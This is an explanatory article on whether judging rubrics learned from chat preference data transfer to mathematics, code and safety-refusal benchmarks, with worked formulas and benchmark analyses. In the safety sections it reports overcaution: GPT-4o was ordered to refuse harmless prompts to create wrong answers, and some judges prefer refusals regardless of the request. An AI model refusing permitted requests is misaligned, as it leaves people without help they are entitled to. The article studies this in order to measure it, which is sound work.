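# Whether judging criteria learned from chat preferences carry over to mathematics, code and safety refusals

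## Judges, criteria and what transfer means

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to say which of two answers is better. Developers use these judges to compare chatbots and to produce feedback for training other models. A judge can rely on standards it learned in training or follow written criteria in its prompt. People can write these criteria by hand, or a program can extract them from examples of which answers people preferred. Those examples often come from ordinary conversation. Criteria extracted from conversation transfer if they also improve a judge's decisions about mathematics, code and requests that a chatbot perhaps should refuse.

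### From one preference to a criterion

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) include an example from their instructions to the people who ranked answers for the chip company NVIDIA. A user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city for the final. The other gives the right date and city but names England. The instructions rank the Spain answer higher, even though it has two mistakes and the other has one, because the user asked who won.

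A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which someone has marked as better. To collect such pairs, Wang and colleagues took prompts from real users, had two language models answer each one, and showed both answers to three to five people working independently. Each person rated the pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and explained the rating in a sentence or two. The researchers averaged the three scores that agreed most and discarded prompts on which even those three were far apart. The final dataset has 40,476 comparisons, including some ties.

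A criterion is a single written statement of what makes an answer better. To be usable, a criterion drawn from a pair has to reproduce the preference people expressed and also help with new questions. For the football question, a reasonable criterion would be that an answer should get the user's main question right, even if it makes smaller mistakes. "Prefer the answer that names Spain" fits the pair just as well but is useless for the next question. "Prefer the answer with fewer errors" sounds general, but it picks the wrong answer in this pair. An organised set of criteria given to a judge is called a rubric, after the scoring guides teachers use.

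### Preferences in weights, preferences in words

The older way to put preference pairs to use is to train a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them two at a time:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer people preferred, y⁻ is the other answer, and r is the network's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make people's choices across the whole collection as probable as possible.

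In *RM-BENCH*, a benchmark for reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had one reward model score three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. Under the formula, those scores would give the correct answer a 50.2% chance of beating the short false answer and a 45.5% chance of beating the longer one. A developer who sees the 4.66 may suspect that length raised the score, but cannot look this up because the preference is encoded in the model's weights.

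*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the Auto-Rubric study, replaces the reward model's weights with a written rubric. A judge model reads the prompt, both answers and the rubric, and ranks the answers. Learning means searching for a better rubric while the judge's weights stay fixed. The judge returns a choice without a calibrated probability, so the relevant measure is how often its choice agrees with the human one.

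Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model needs about as much computation per decision as generating a single token (a word or a piece of one), whereas a language model may write hundreds of tokens before it reaches a verdict. But the language model can apply a written rubric, which people can read, dispute and edit. Editing the rubric can matter a good deal. *PReMISE* (2026), a study of how to audit rubrics, treats the same judge with two different rubrics as two different evaluators.

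How useful a readable rubric is depends on how the judge applies it. The judge can score an answer on each criterion separately, with a formula taking the weighted average, so a reader can see which criterion lowered the score. Or it can read the whole rubric and give one overall verdict. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, concentrates on item-by-item scoring because it is easier to inspect. Xie and colleagues use a single verdict. Their judge must explain its ranking, but readers can't tell how much each criterion counted.

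Rubric-based judging is widely used in 2026 to train and test models. *The Rules of the Game* covers applications including research reports, medical questions and agents that operate software tools. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots in which a language model grades conversations against criteria that physicians wrote.

### Why developers want criteria that travel

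HealthBench gives each conversation its own criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used strong language models to do the same for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. The models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. A question-specific rubric can name the facts that a good answer must contain, but each new question needs a new rubric, and the rubric's quality depends on the reference answer and the model that wrote it. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed list for all prompts, with items such as being concise and containing correct information.

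Rubrics for a whole domain, such as medicine, fall between these extremes. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, order the range by how much the criteria depend on the question, and they observe that using fixed principles means assuming those principles carry over from one input to another. That assumption may hold for some kinds of question and fail for others.

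Developers have good reason to hope that the criteria transfer. Human preferences are expensive to collect, especially outside everyday conversation. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science and mathematics questions, and work experience in software engineering for code. More than 6,400 people took part in the whole project. If criteria from general conversation also worked for specialist questions, developers could skip much of that recruitment. They could also inspect and correct one short document instead of thousands of question-specific rubrics. A judge in daily use also receives requests that no dataset anticipated, and general criteria may be the only ones available for these.

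### What counts as transfer

Transfer is a gain in accuracy over the unguided judge, meaning the same judge without a rubric, in a domain that contributed nothing to the criteria:

transfer in domain D = accuracy in D with the rubric − accuracy in D without it

The two scores being subtracted must come from the same model, the same questions and, if the judge votes several times on each question, the same number of votes. The test domain must also be absent from the data used to learn the criteria. This condition holds fairly well for one of the rubrics of Xie and colleagues, which they extracted from the general-conversation part of HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators for that part were told to skip tasks that required non-trivial code and requests for unsafe content. Mathematics belonged to a separate science subset, but no similar rule excluded occasional calculations from the general part.

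If a hypothetical judge picks the correct mathematical solution in 90% of pairs both with and without a chat-derived rubric (one extracted from pairs taken from general conversation), transfer is zero. If a weaker judge improves from 60% to 66% with the rubric, transfer is 6 points, even though that judge is still less accurate. Transfer can also be negative. For example, a criterion about clear presentation might lead a judge to prefer a neatly laid-out proof that is wrong.

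The baseline matters because a good judgement can come from three sources. One is the judge's own ability, since a model that can solve an equation has a fair chance of spotting a wrong solution unaided. *S2J* (2025), a study of judges that reason in text before they decide, reports that models with stronger problem-solving skills also judge better, but that models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve.

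A judge's verdicts also depend on the text of the criteria, which specifies what to look for and what to rank above other things, and on the preferences stored in the judge's trained weights. Reward models are built to hold such preferences, but general-purpose judges have them too, because developers commonly train chat models on human preferences and examples of refusal before anyone uses them as judges. A model that has learnt to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions will probably favour a refusal in another model's answer, even if no criterion calls for it.

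Comparing the same judge with and without a rubric holds its ability and stored preferences fixed, because the weights do not change. But it does not fully isolate the effect of the criteria's wording. Almost any extra instructions might make a judge reason at greater length, and the measured difference would include that effect. Testing whether these particular criteria matter requires a further comparison, with a different rubric or a generic handwritten prompt. Comparing a rubric-guided judge with a reward model isolates the rubric's effect even less well, because both the weights and the text change, so the judge may win for reasons unrelated to the rubric.

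The sources also interact. A short rubric can't teach a judge calculus, but if judges often misjudge answers to problems they can solve, as *S2J* reports, a rubric could help by getting a judge to check steps it was already able to check. Xie and colleagues similarly describe their own method as a multiplier of the judge's capability, not a substitute for it.

### Checkable answers and policies

In mathematics and code, a fact usually settles which answer is right. A program can compare a result with the known solution or run the submitted code against tests, and developers can train models on such checks without any preference pairs. Gunjal and colleagues show that such a check is formally a rubric with a single criterion, that the answer matches the known one. A judge with a chat-derived rubric lacks that criterion. It is given two solutions without an answer key, and a general instruction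 to be accurate does not supply the correct answer. The benchmark can still score the judge's choice against the known solution or test results rather than opinion.

Human preferences about code need not track correctness. In one comparison on the documentation page for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* dataset, a user wants a single sign changed in a Python program. Both answers change it, but all three annotators preferred the one that reprinted the whole corrected program over the one that gave only the new line, and two of them cited its completeness. That is a sensible preference about convenience, but a test of correctness would not measure it.

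No calculation can show whether a response to a risky request is correct. Liu and colleagues' benchmark includes should-refuse prompts, which are harmful ("How to make a bomb?"), and should-respond prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless ("How to kill an enemy in Video Game?"). It marks the refusal as correct for the first kind and the helpful answer as correct for the second. Whether the same polite refusal is right therefore depends on the prompt, and a judge cannot get both kinds right by following "be helpful" or "be cautious" alone.

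Whoever writes the policy decides where the line runs between the two kinds. The annotation guidelines of Wang and colleagues mention a novelist who wants to know what ingredients a hero could use for a makeshift bomb. Annotators had to flag that request as unsafe and skip it, whatever the writer's purpose. Another developer might want a chatbot to help with the scene but stay vague about the chemistry. There is no such choice to make in mathematics. A chat-derived rubric could improve judgements of risky requests only if its general wording favoured the same responses as the benchmark's policy, or prompted the judge to apply what its own safety training already contains.

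## How criteria are extracted from chat preferences, and what they contain

Xie and colleagues turn preference pairs into a rubric with five dimensions, each with a few specific checks. A language model writes criteria for one pair at a time, a judge tests them on that pair, and a program picks a varied subset.

### From one pair to a rubric

The extracting model reads the prompt, both answers, the human choice and the annotators' comments. It then writes a few criteria that could explain the choice.

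For the football question, the first draft might be "Prefer the answer with fewer errors". A judge ranks the two answers with it, without seeing which one people preferred. The judge picks the answer that names England, so the draft fails. The extracting model receives the failed criterion with feedback on the wrong ranking and writes another. The second draft might be "Prefer the answer that gets the main question right, even if it makes smaller mistakes". The loop ends when the judge's choice matches the human one, or after 10 rounds.

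On pairs from HelpSteer3, first drafts matched the human choice 86.1% of the time. This rose to 92.7% after two rounds of revision and 95.8% by the last round. Xie and colleagues also ran the loop on pairs made from the scores in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), where GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored answers in place of human annotators. On those pairs, the match rose from 93.9% to 99.2%. Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's scoring follows more regular patterns than people's choices do.

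These figures are easy to overinterpret because the loop does not check whether the judge would have picked the preferred answer without any criteria. It also tests each criterion on the same pair that produced it, so "Prefer the answer that names Spain" would pass in the first round.

The program works through the data in batches of 10 pairs and pools the resulting criteria. After each batch it updates a core set of criteria, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. It stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing new. When Xie and colleagues ran it on HelpSteer3, it stopped after seven batches with a core set of about 60 criteria, having used 70 of the 4,626 available pairs, or 1.5%. A language model then sorts the core set into at most five dimensions. Each dimension is a general statement that should apply to any prompt, and the checks beneath it cover narrower cases.

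### Measuring whether a criterion is new

Many pairs lead to much the same criterion, so the program needs a measure of what each one adds. It first converts every criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow. Two criteria that make the same point lie along the same line, while two unrelated ones stand at right angles. The measure is called the coding rate:

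R(E) = ½ ln det(I + E Eᵀ / (m ε²))

Here m is the number of criteria, E is a matrix with one embedding in each column, and I is the identity matrix. The tolerance ε sets how coarsely the measure treats differences. The determinant, det, grows as the embeddings spread out in more directions, so a varied set of criteria scores higher than a set of near-copies.

If each criterion is an arrow of length 1 and the tolerance ε is 0.5, so that ε² is 0.25, a single criterion such as "get the facts right" scores ½ ln(1 + 1/0.25) = 0.805. Adding an unrelated criterion, such as "follow the requested format", at right angles to the first raises the score to ½ ln(3 × 3) = 1.099, because each of the two directions contributes a factor of 1 + 1/(2 × 0.25) = 3.

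If the third criterion is a word-for-word copy of the first, the doubled direction contributes 1 + 2/(3 × 0.25) = 3.667 and the other contributes 1 + 1/(3 × 0.25) = 2.333. The score falls to ½ ln(3.667 × 2.333) = 1.073 because the copy adds no new direction but raises m, which the formula divides by. Any third arrow in the same plane as the first two gives the same score, including a blend such as "get the facts right in the requested format" if its arrow lies there. A criterion at right angles to the first two would raise the score to 1.271.

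Once new batches bring mostly copies and blends of existing criteria, the score barely rises, so the program stops selecting after two consecutive batches with a gain below 0.002.

Xie and colleagues take this early halt as a sign that a tiny share of the data holds the core of people's preferences, but the formula itself partly explains the halt. The measure comes from work on data compression. In *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2020), Yu, Chan and colleagues used it to train image classifiers, multiplying the term after I by d, the number of entries in each embedding. Xie and colleagues leave d out. Without it, embeddings of length 1 can never score more than 1/(2ε²), which is 2 in the example above, however many criteria are added. If every criterion were at right angles to all the others, the third would add 0.172 and the sixty-first only 0.001. With d restored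 and embeddings of 1,024 entries, the sixty-first would add about 1.6. The exact numbers depend on the tolerance, but gains would shrink quickly under the simplified formula even if each new criterion captured a new consideration.

The coding rate also measures only how much criteria differ. A criterion that fits a single odd prompt is very different from the rest, so it may score well but be of little use elsewhere.

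### What each step contributes

Xie and colleagues changed one step at a time and measured the effect on two benchmarks, RM-Bench (by Liu and colleagues) and RewardBench 2, which covers six kinds of judgement, including factuality, mathematics and safety. The scores match those of Xie and colleagues' judge based on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba.

| Version of the procedure | RewardBench 2 (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
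|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 75.55 | 85.67 |
| Full procedure | 82.27 | 88.11 |
| One draft per pair, no revision | 79.84 | 86.07 |
| Revision without sight of the failed criteria | 81.98 | 85.79 |
| Random selection from the pool | 79.11 | 86.80 |
| Flat list instead of dimensions and checks | 81.14 | 87.41 |
| Five general statements, no checks | 80.77 | 87.59 |

Every step helps on both benchmarks. Criteria drafted once and never revised provide nearly two thirds of the total gain over the unguided judge on RewardBench 2, but only about a sixth on RM-Bench, where most of the gain comes from revising with the failed criteria in view. Choosing criteria for diversity beats choosing at random by 3.16 points on RewardBench 2 and 1.31 on RM-Bench. This is decent evidence that the coding rate is useful, even if the stopping point is debatable.

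In the last row, which matters most for transfer, five general statements about accuracy, instructions, clarity and the like, with nothing listed under them, produce almost four fifths of the gain on both benchmarks. Xie and colleagues' judge voted ten times on each RewardBench 2 question but only once on each RM-Bench question, so differences of a few tenths of a point on RM-Bench deserve little weight.

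### Other methods and how they check their criteria

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and a language model judges answers by them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), which predates Auto-Rubric, works backwards from preferences to principles. Its program prompts a language model for several principles that might explain each pair, groups similar ones by their embeddings, and keeps one at random from each group. The program then tests each remaining principle on every training pair, using the model to label whether the principle favours the first answer, favours the second or does not apply.

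The program discards principles that don't help recover the labels and, by default, those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones. A principle about naming Spain would fail the 10% threshold. Auto-Rubric's loop has no equivalent filter, because it tests a criterion only on its own pair and relies on the selection and sorting steps to remove oddities. When Findeis and colleagues removed testing and filtering, agreement with the labels fell in all four of their settings, and no other removal reduced it as much.

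By contrast, Wang and Xiong (2025) checked nothing during extraction in *AutoRule*. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 256 pairs from UltraFeedback, told it which answer had won, and asked it to explain why. They then had it extract rules from the long chain of thought it wrote before answering, rather than from its final explanation. The model then merged duplicates, which typically shrank the list to 1–2% of its original length and left 25 rules for UltraFeedback.

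Wang and Xiong measured how well the rules matched preferences only afterwards, on 1,024 new pairs. Individual rules agreed with the labels between 66.6% and 85.5% of the time. The two rules about brevity agreed least, and a rule to check answers against the given context and avoid unsupported claims agreed most. These percentages include only pairs on which a rule separated the two answers, so a rule that rarely applies can still score highly. The rules were also used differently from Auto-Rubric's. A small model checked each answer against every rule, and the share of rules satisfied became part of the reward for training a chatbot.

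Auto-Rubric's extra steps do not clearly produce a better rubric than the 2024 method. The two methods choose criteria quite differently, but judges often score about the same with either. Xie and colleagues tested both with six judge models. On RM-Bench, Auto-Rubric's HelpSteer3 rubric scored higher with four of the six, but never by more than 0.74 points, and it scored 1.72 points lower with Qwen3-14B. On RewardBench 2, each method scored higher with three judges. Auto-Rubric's largest lead there was with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 78.56%, compared with 75.01% using the 2024 method.

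### Two rubrics from two kinds of chat data

Xie and colleagues publish one rubric extracted from HelpSteer3 and another from UltraFeedback. The first four dimensions nearly coincide.

| From HelpSteer3 (human choices) | From UltraFeedback (GPT-4's scores) |
|---|---|
| **Factual accuracy:** stay consistent with established facts and sources, invent nothing | **Factual accuracy:** get technical, scientific and mathematical claims right, correct false premises |
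| **Adherence to the prompt:** supply the structure, format and quantity the user asked for | **Explicit requirements:** answer every part, respect formats, use only valid functions and libraries |
| **Clarity:** concise wording and a structure that suits the task | **Clarity and logic:** step-by-step explanations that a reader can follow and verify |
| **Comprehensive coverage:** address all parts of the prompt in enough detail | **Depth and relevance:** concrete examples and practical guidance for the user's situation |
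| **Narrative fidelity:** preserve tone, characters and the rules of a fictional world | **Ethics and user alignment:** respectful language, useful help, openness about uncertainty |

The overlap is some evidence that the procedure does not produce a wholly different rubric from each new dataset. But the source data still affects the rubric. People often ask chatbots for stories and role-play, and the fifth of the HelpSteer3 rubric's five dimensions covers these requests. That dimension has no obvious use for a judge comparing two algebra solutions.

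Xie and colleagues estimated what each HelpSteer3 dimension contributes by removing it and measuring the drop in accuracy. Removing clarity lowered accuracy most, by 7.09 points, followed by comprehensive coverage (4.78), factual accuracy (4.42), adherence to the prompt (3.72) and narrative fidelity (3.68). No dimension is a strong guide alone, since each pointed to the preferred answer between 59% and 68% of the time where it applied. Clarity and coverage can also conflict, because clarity favours concise answers and coverage favours complete ones. The rubric assigns no weights to resolve such conflicts, so the outcome depends on the judge.

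In the first version of the study, posted in October 2025, many of the checks from HelpSteer3 concern a single prompt. One is about character motives in the video game *Undertale*, and another specifies which early sound cartoon should be credited as a milestone. These checks resemble "Prefer the answer that names Spain". They passed the test on their own pair, were selected and appeared in the finished rubric. A later version replaces them with general checks, such as keeping terminology consistent or explaining trade-offs.

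Both versions report the same benchmark scores for the rubric, including 88.11% on RM-Bench for the Qwen3-32B judge, so it is unclear which wording produced them. If the judge used the original checks, any gain in mathematics must have come mainly from the five general statements, because advice about cartoons doesn't help in judging mathematics. The revised checks could plausibly help more widely.

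### What the source data left out

A rubric learned from preference data can only reflect the choices in that data. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues used automated and manual filters to remove prompts and answers that might be unsafe. The filters covered profanity, harmful or illegal content, stereotypes and personal information. Annotators were also instructed to skip unsafe requests.

Pairs in which one model helps with a dangerous request and the other declines should therefore be almost absent. Some harmless prompts may still have drawn a needless refusal from one of the models, and people would usually have preferred the helpful answer. A judge could learn from these pairs to penalise refusals but not when to reward them, which matters when it judges responses to harmful requests.

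Xie and colleagues also used only the general part of the dataset, which has 18,638 comparisons with prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. They excluded 4,918 comparisons in science and mathematics, 8,857 in code and 8,063 in languages other than English. The annotators with science degrees and programming experience worked on those specialist parts, so the rubric contains little of their knowledge of how to judge a proof or a program.

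UltraFeedback is less suitable for testing transfer. Cui and colleagues collected its 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets, which include reasoning problems and technical requests as well as ordinary chat. The rubric extracted from UltraFeedback mentions mathematical claims, units, code libraries and programming environments. Wang and Xiong extracted similar rules from the same dataset, including one about correct formulas and error-free code. If the UltraFeedback rubric improves judgements of code, that could be because its criteria came partly from code. The HelpSteer3 rubric gives a fairer test because its dimensions mention neither code nor mathematics.

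### What the extracting model may add

A criterion in the finished rubric may not have come from the preference data. The extracting model was trained on a great deal of text about good writing and good answers, so it could probably produce a sensible rubric without seeing any preference pairs.

The instructions to the model make this more likely. In the first version of Auto-Rubric, the prompt lists factual correctness, depth of reasoning, clarity, completeness, style, helpfulness and common pitfalls as possible subjects for criteria. Three of the five HelpSteer3 dimensions (accuracy, clarity and coverage) closely follow that list. The emphasis on following instructions exactly probably came more from the data, and the dimension on fictional characters almost certainly did. The later version's prompt drops the list and just tells the model to write criteria that rank the two answers correctly.

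The choice of extracting model also affects how well a rubric works. On RewardBench 2, GPT-4o scored 71.96% as a judge with no rubric, 74.53% with its own rubric, and 79.02% with one from Qwen3-32B. Xie and colleagues read this as proof that the better rubric captures something general about quality. It also shows that a rubric's contents depend on more than the preference pairs. Because they chose Qwen3-32B as the extracting model after comparing results on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, their later scores on those two benchmarks may be slightly inflated.

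Findeis and colleagues tested whether extracted principles come from the data or from the model's own preferences. They took pairs from AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons each judged by four people, and swapped every label so that the answer people had rejected counted as the better one. On 65 unseen pairs, GPT-4o without any principles agreed with the swapped labels only 27% of the time. With principles extracted from 65 other swapped pairs, it agreed 66% of the time. Those principles must have come from the data, since they contradict what the model would otherwise prefer.

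With the original labels, the principles made almost no difference, because GPT-4o agreed with people about as well without them. Most chat preferences resemble the original labels in this way, so an extracted criterion such as "be accurate" may describe the data perfectly yet add no information the judge lacks. The benefit also depends on the judge's ability to use the principles. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the swapped labels when given the same principles.

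The swapped labels also show that a rubric can describe preferences without justifying them. When Findeis and colleagues looked for biases in three datasets, a principle favouring overly long answers matched the labels slightly more often than not in each. Some of the lists of principles they extracted from AlpacaEval recommended verbose or redundant answers. They caution that such a principle correlates with people's choices but may not be what the annotators had in mind, and that several different lists can fit the same data equally well. Auto-Rubric's published dimensions include no principle that openly favours verbosity. People may not have rewarded length in the 70 pairs, or the extracting model may have described a preference for length more favourably, as "comprehensive coverage".

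The ethics dimension from UltraFeedback is the hardest to trace. Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score answers on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not harmlessness, and they did not deliberately add conversations about safety. Yet Wang and Xiong, using a different model and procedure, also extracted a rule from UltraFeedback about ethics, legal compliance and referral to professionals.

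Two methods found something similar, which suggests a real pattern in the dataset. The ordinary conversations probably included some sensitive requests, and GPT-4's safety training may have influenced its scores on them. But the two models that extracted the criteria had presumably absorbed similar ideas about responsible answers, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

The dimension has little to do with danger, despite its title. In the first version, one of its five checks concerns offensive or harmful terms, and the others cover practical solutions, the user's role, follow-up questions and openness about confidence. The later version adds a warning against evasive answers when there is a safe way to help, which would favour a helpful response to a harmless request that sounds alarming. Neither rubric includes an instruction to prefer refusing harmful requests.

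## What a per-domain benchmark score measures

Researchers test whether a chat-derived rubric helps with mathematics, code or refusals by running the judge on a benchmark, a collection of prompts whose answers someone has already marked right or wrong. A score of 80% in code means that the judge picked the answer marked right in 80% of the code comparisons. The skill this takes depends on how the benchmark's makers produced the wrong answers, and their methods vary a good deal between domains.

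### How RM-Bench makes its wrong answers

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write most of the answers in RM-Bench.

| Domain | Prompts | Answer marked correct | Answer marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o's answer | The same answer with a factual error added |
| Mathematics | 529 | A GPT-4o solution with the right result | A GPT-4o solution with a wrong result |
| Code | 228 | A GPT-4o program that passes the tests | A GPT-4o program that fails them |
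| Safety, should-respond | 157 | A helpful answer from GPT-4o | A refusal from GPT-4o under orders to be over-cautious |
| Safety, should-refuse | 284 | A refusal from GPT-4o | A harmful answer from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 |

For RM-Bench's chat domain, Liu and colleagues kept only prompts about facts. They prompted GPT-4o with 23 examples of how to corrupt a sentence, such as saying that the human knee has a third cruciate ligament. People then checked that each original was accurate and each corrupted copy was false. The judge therefore has to spot which of two similar texts contains a wrong fact. The people who ranked HelpSteer3's answers also cared about completeness and format, so even a gain in the chat domain is partly a gain on a new task.

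The number of chat prompts is uncertain because Liu and colleagues list 129 in their table of statistics but 183 in their text. Their published scores fit 183. One reward model scored 33.88% on a set of chat comparisons with three per prompt, which equals 186 out of 549 (183 × 3). No whole number out of 387 (129 × 3) gives that percentage. Liu and colleagues also report starting with 447 mathematics problems and keeping 529, so some problems supply more than one pair unless one figure is a mistake.

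For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o solutions to the same problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. One task asks for a Python function that rounds to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The correct program handles halves explicitly, while the wrong one uses Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14. Both answers are tidy and address the question. In mathematics, the longest versions of the right and wrong solutions have the same average length, 720 tokens. To choose reliably, a judge has to know how the function behaves or work through the steps.

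Safety pairs require a different decision, because one answer helps and the other declines. A judge can usually tell which is which from the first few words, so the score mostly reflects which kind of response the judge favours. StableLM 2 12B Chat, an older open-weight model, preferred the refusal in 99% of should-refuse comparisons where both answers had the same style. On should-respond prompts, it preferred the helpful answer in only 38%, which suggests that the 99% reflects a general preference for refusals more than good judgement.

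Liu and colleagues' safety score gives equal weight to prompts that should be refused and prompts that should be answered, so a judge that always preferred refusals would get 50%. If every prompt counted equally, the same judge would get 64%, because more of the benchmark's prompts should be refused.

### The style grid

Judges often favour long, neatly formatted answers, whether or not they are right. To measure this, Liu and colleagues made three versions of every answer. GPT-4o's original was detailed and used Markdown, a markup language for headings, bold text and lists. They had GPT-4o remove the formatting to get a detailed plain version, then summarise that to get a concise one. Three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one give nine comparisons for each prompt:

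| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct: detailed and formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons, the same style in normal ones and the plainer style in hard ones. Let a₁₂ be the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is concise (style 1) and the wrong one is detailed (style 2), and so on up to style 3. Each level of difficulty averages three cells of the grid:

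easy = (a₂₁ + a₃₁ + a₃₂) / 3

normal = (a₁₁ + a₂₂ + a₃₃) / 3

hard = (a₁₂ + a₁₃ + a₂₃) / 3

The domain score averages all nine cells. Since each level holds exactly three of them,

domain score = (easy + normal + hard) / 3

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model in Liu and colleagues' 2024 ranking, scored 94.72% on easy chat comparisons, 79.96% on normal ones and 33.88% on hard ones. Its published chat score, 69.52%, is the mean of these three. Readers can use the same calculation to check any RM-Bench results table that lists both domains and difficulty levels.

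The identity also shows how much style can affect a domain score. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model in the same ranking, scored 82.70% on normal chat comparisons, less than 3 points above the Skywork model. But its overall chat score of 78.63% was 9 points above Skywork's, because it got 80.33% of the hard comparisons right. The two models are about equally good at spotting a wrong fact when style gives no hint, and differ mainly in how much length and formatting sway them.

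A rubric can raise a mathematics score without making the judge any better at mathematics. Suppose it reduces the influence of formatting on the judge's decisions, so that hard accuracy rises by 9 points while easy and normal accuracy stay the same. The domain score then rises by 3 points. This improvement is useful, but a rise in normal accuracy would be better evidence that the judge finds more errors.

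### RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge four answers to most prompts, only one of which is correct. Guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on RM-Bench. A judge that is right about 90% of pairs would rank the correct answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Scores on the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

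| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree that it is accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the right result, which the researchers checked by hand |
| Safety | 450 | It declines the request |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the actual question, not a slightly altered one |
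| Ties | 102 | It is one of several valid answers |

The counts add up to 1,865, although Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists 1,824 items. The benchmark has six domains, none of them code, and the official overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores.

About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unreleased questions from WildChat users. HelpSteer3's general part also draws on WildChat, so a rubric learned from it is tested on new prompts from a similar kind of user. RewardBench 2 is therefore a less demanding test of transfer than RM-Bench, whose mathematics and code prompts come from existing technical test sets.

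The Ties domain covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of its score depends on whether every correct answer gets a higher rating than every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. If a judge rates "red" 9, "green" 7 and "brown" 6, it ranks both correct answers above the wrong one. But the 1-point gap between green and brown is smaller than the 2-point gap between red and green, so an arbitrary preference affects the ratings more than correctness does.

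A judge that only picks a winner must be adapted for this test. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts with language-model judges, one asking for the best of four answers and the other for a rating of each answer out of 10. They reported the better result for each model.

The safety domain uses prompts and marking rules adapted from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should decline a request. It leaves out categories where people disagree about the right behaviour, and sets one refusal against three answers that comply. A judge that always preferred refusals would score close to 100%, so excessive caution has to be measured with other prompts, such as RM-Bench's should-respond prompts.

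*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on questions with checkable answers. It has 350 pairs of answers: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer in each pair, as in RM-Bench's mathematics and code domains.

The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets no credit if it contradicts itself. A judge that guesses at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picks the answer shown first would score zero. This helps explain why PandaLM, an early judge model, scored only 13%. Reward models score each answer separately, so order cannot affect them and guessing would give them 50%.

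The model that writes the answers also affects how hard they are to judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, judged 64.3% of the GPT-4o pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of the pairs that Tan and colleagues made from its own answers. RM-Bench also relies on GPT-4o, so its errors may be unusually hard for a GPT-4o judge to spot.

### How domains add up to an overall score

RM-Bench's official average is domain-weighted, meaning that every domain counts equally. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.5% in chat, 60.6% in mathematics, 54.5% in code and 95.7% in safety, which gives 70.1%. Multiplying each score by its domain's number of prompts gives a prompt-weighted average instead:

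(129 × 69.5 + 529 × 60.6 + 228 × 54.5 + 441 × 95.7) / 1,327 = 72.1

Counting should-respond and should-refuse prompts separately raises this to 72.3. In either case the model has gained about 2 points without judging anything differently.

The choice of weighting can reverse a ranking. NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B-Reward has an official average of 69.5%, ahead of InternLM2-7B-Reward at 67.1%. When each domain is weighted by its number of prompts, InternLM2 leads by 71.4% to 70.1%, because it is better at mathematics, which has the most prompts.

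The weighting affects how large a rubric's benefit appears. A rubric that adds 4 points in chat and nothing elsewhere raises the domain-weighted average by 1 point but the prompt-weighted average by only 0.4. If the 4 points come in mathematics instead, the prompt-weighted gain is 1.6. An overall average can therefore rise even when the benefit doesn't transfer beyond chat at all, especially under domain weighting, where chat makes up a quarter of the score.

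RewardBench 2 gives each domain equal weight, so each Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as each Focus prompt. JudgeBench gives each prompt equal weight, which puts GPT-4o's overall score at 56.6%. It would be 59.8% if the four categories counted equally.

### How much of a difference could be chance

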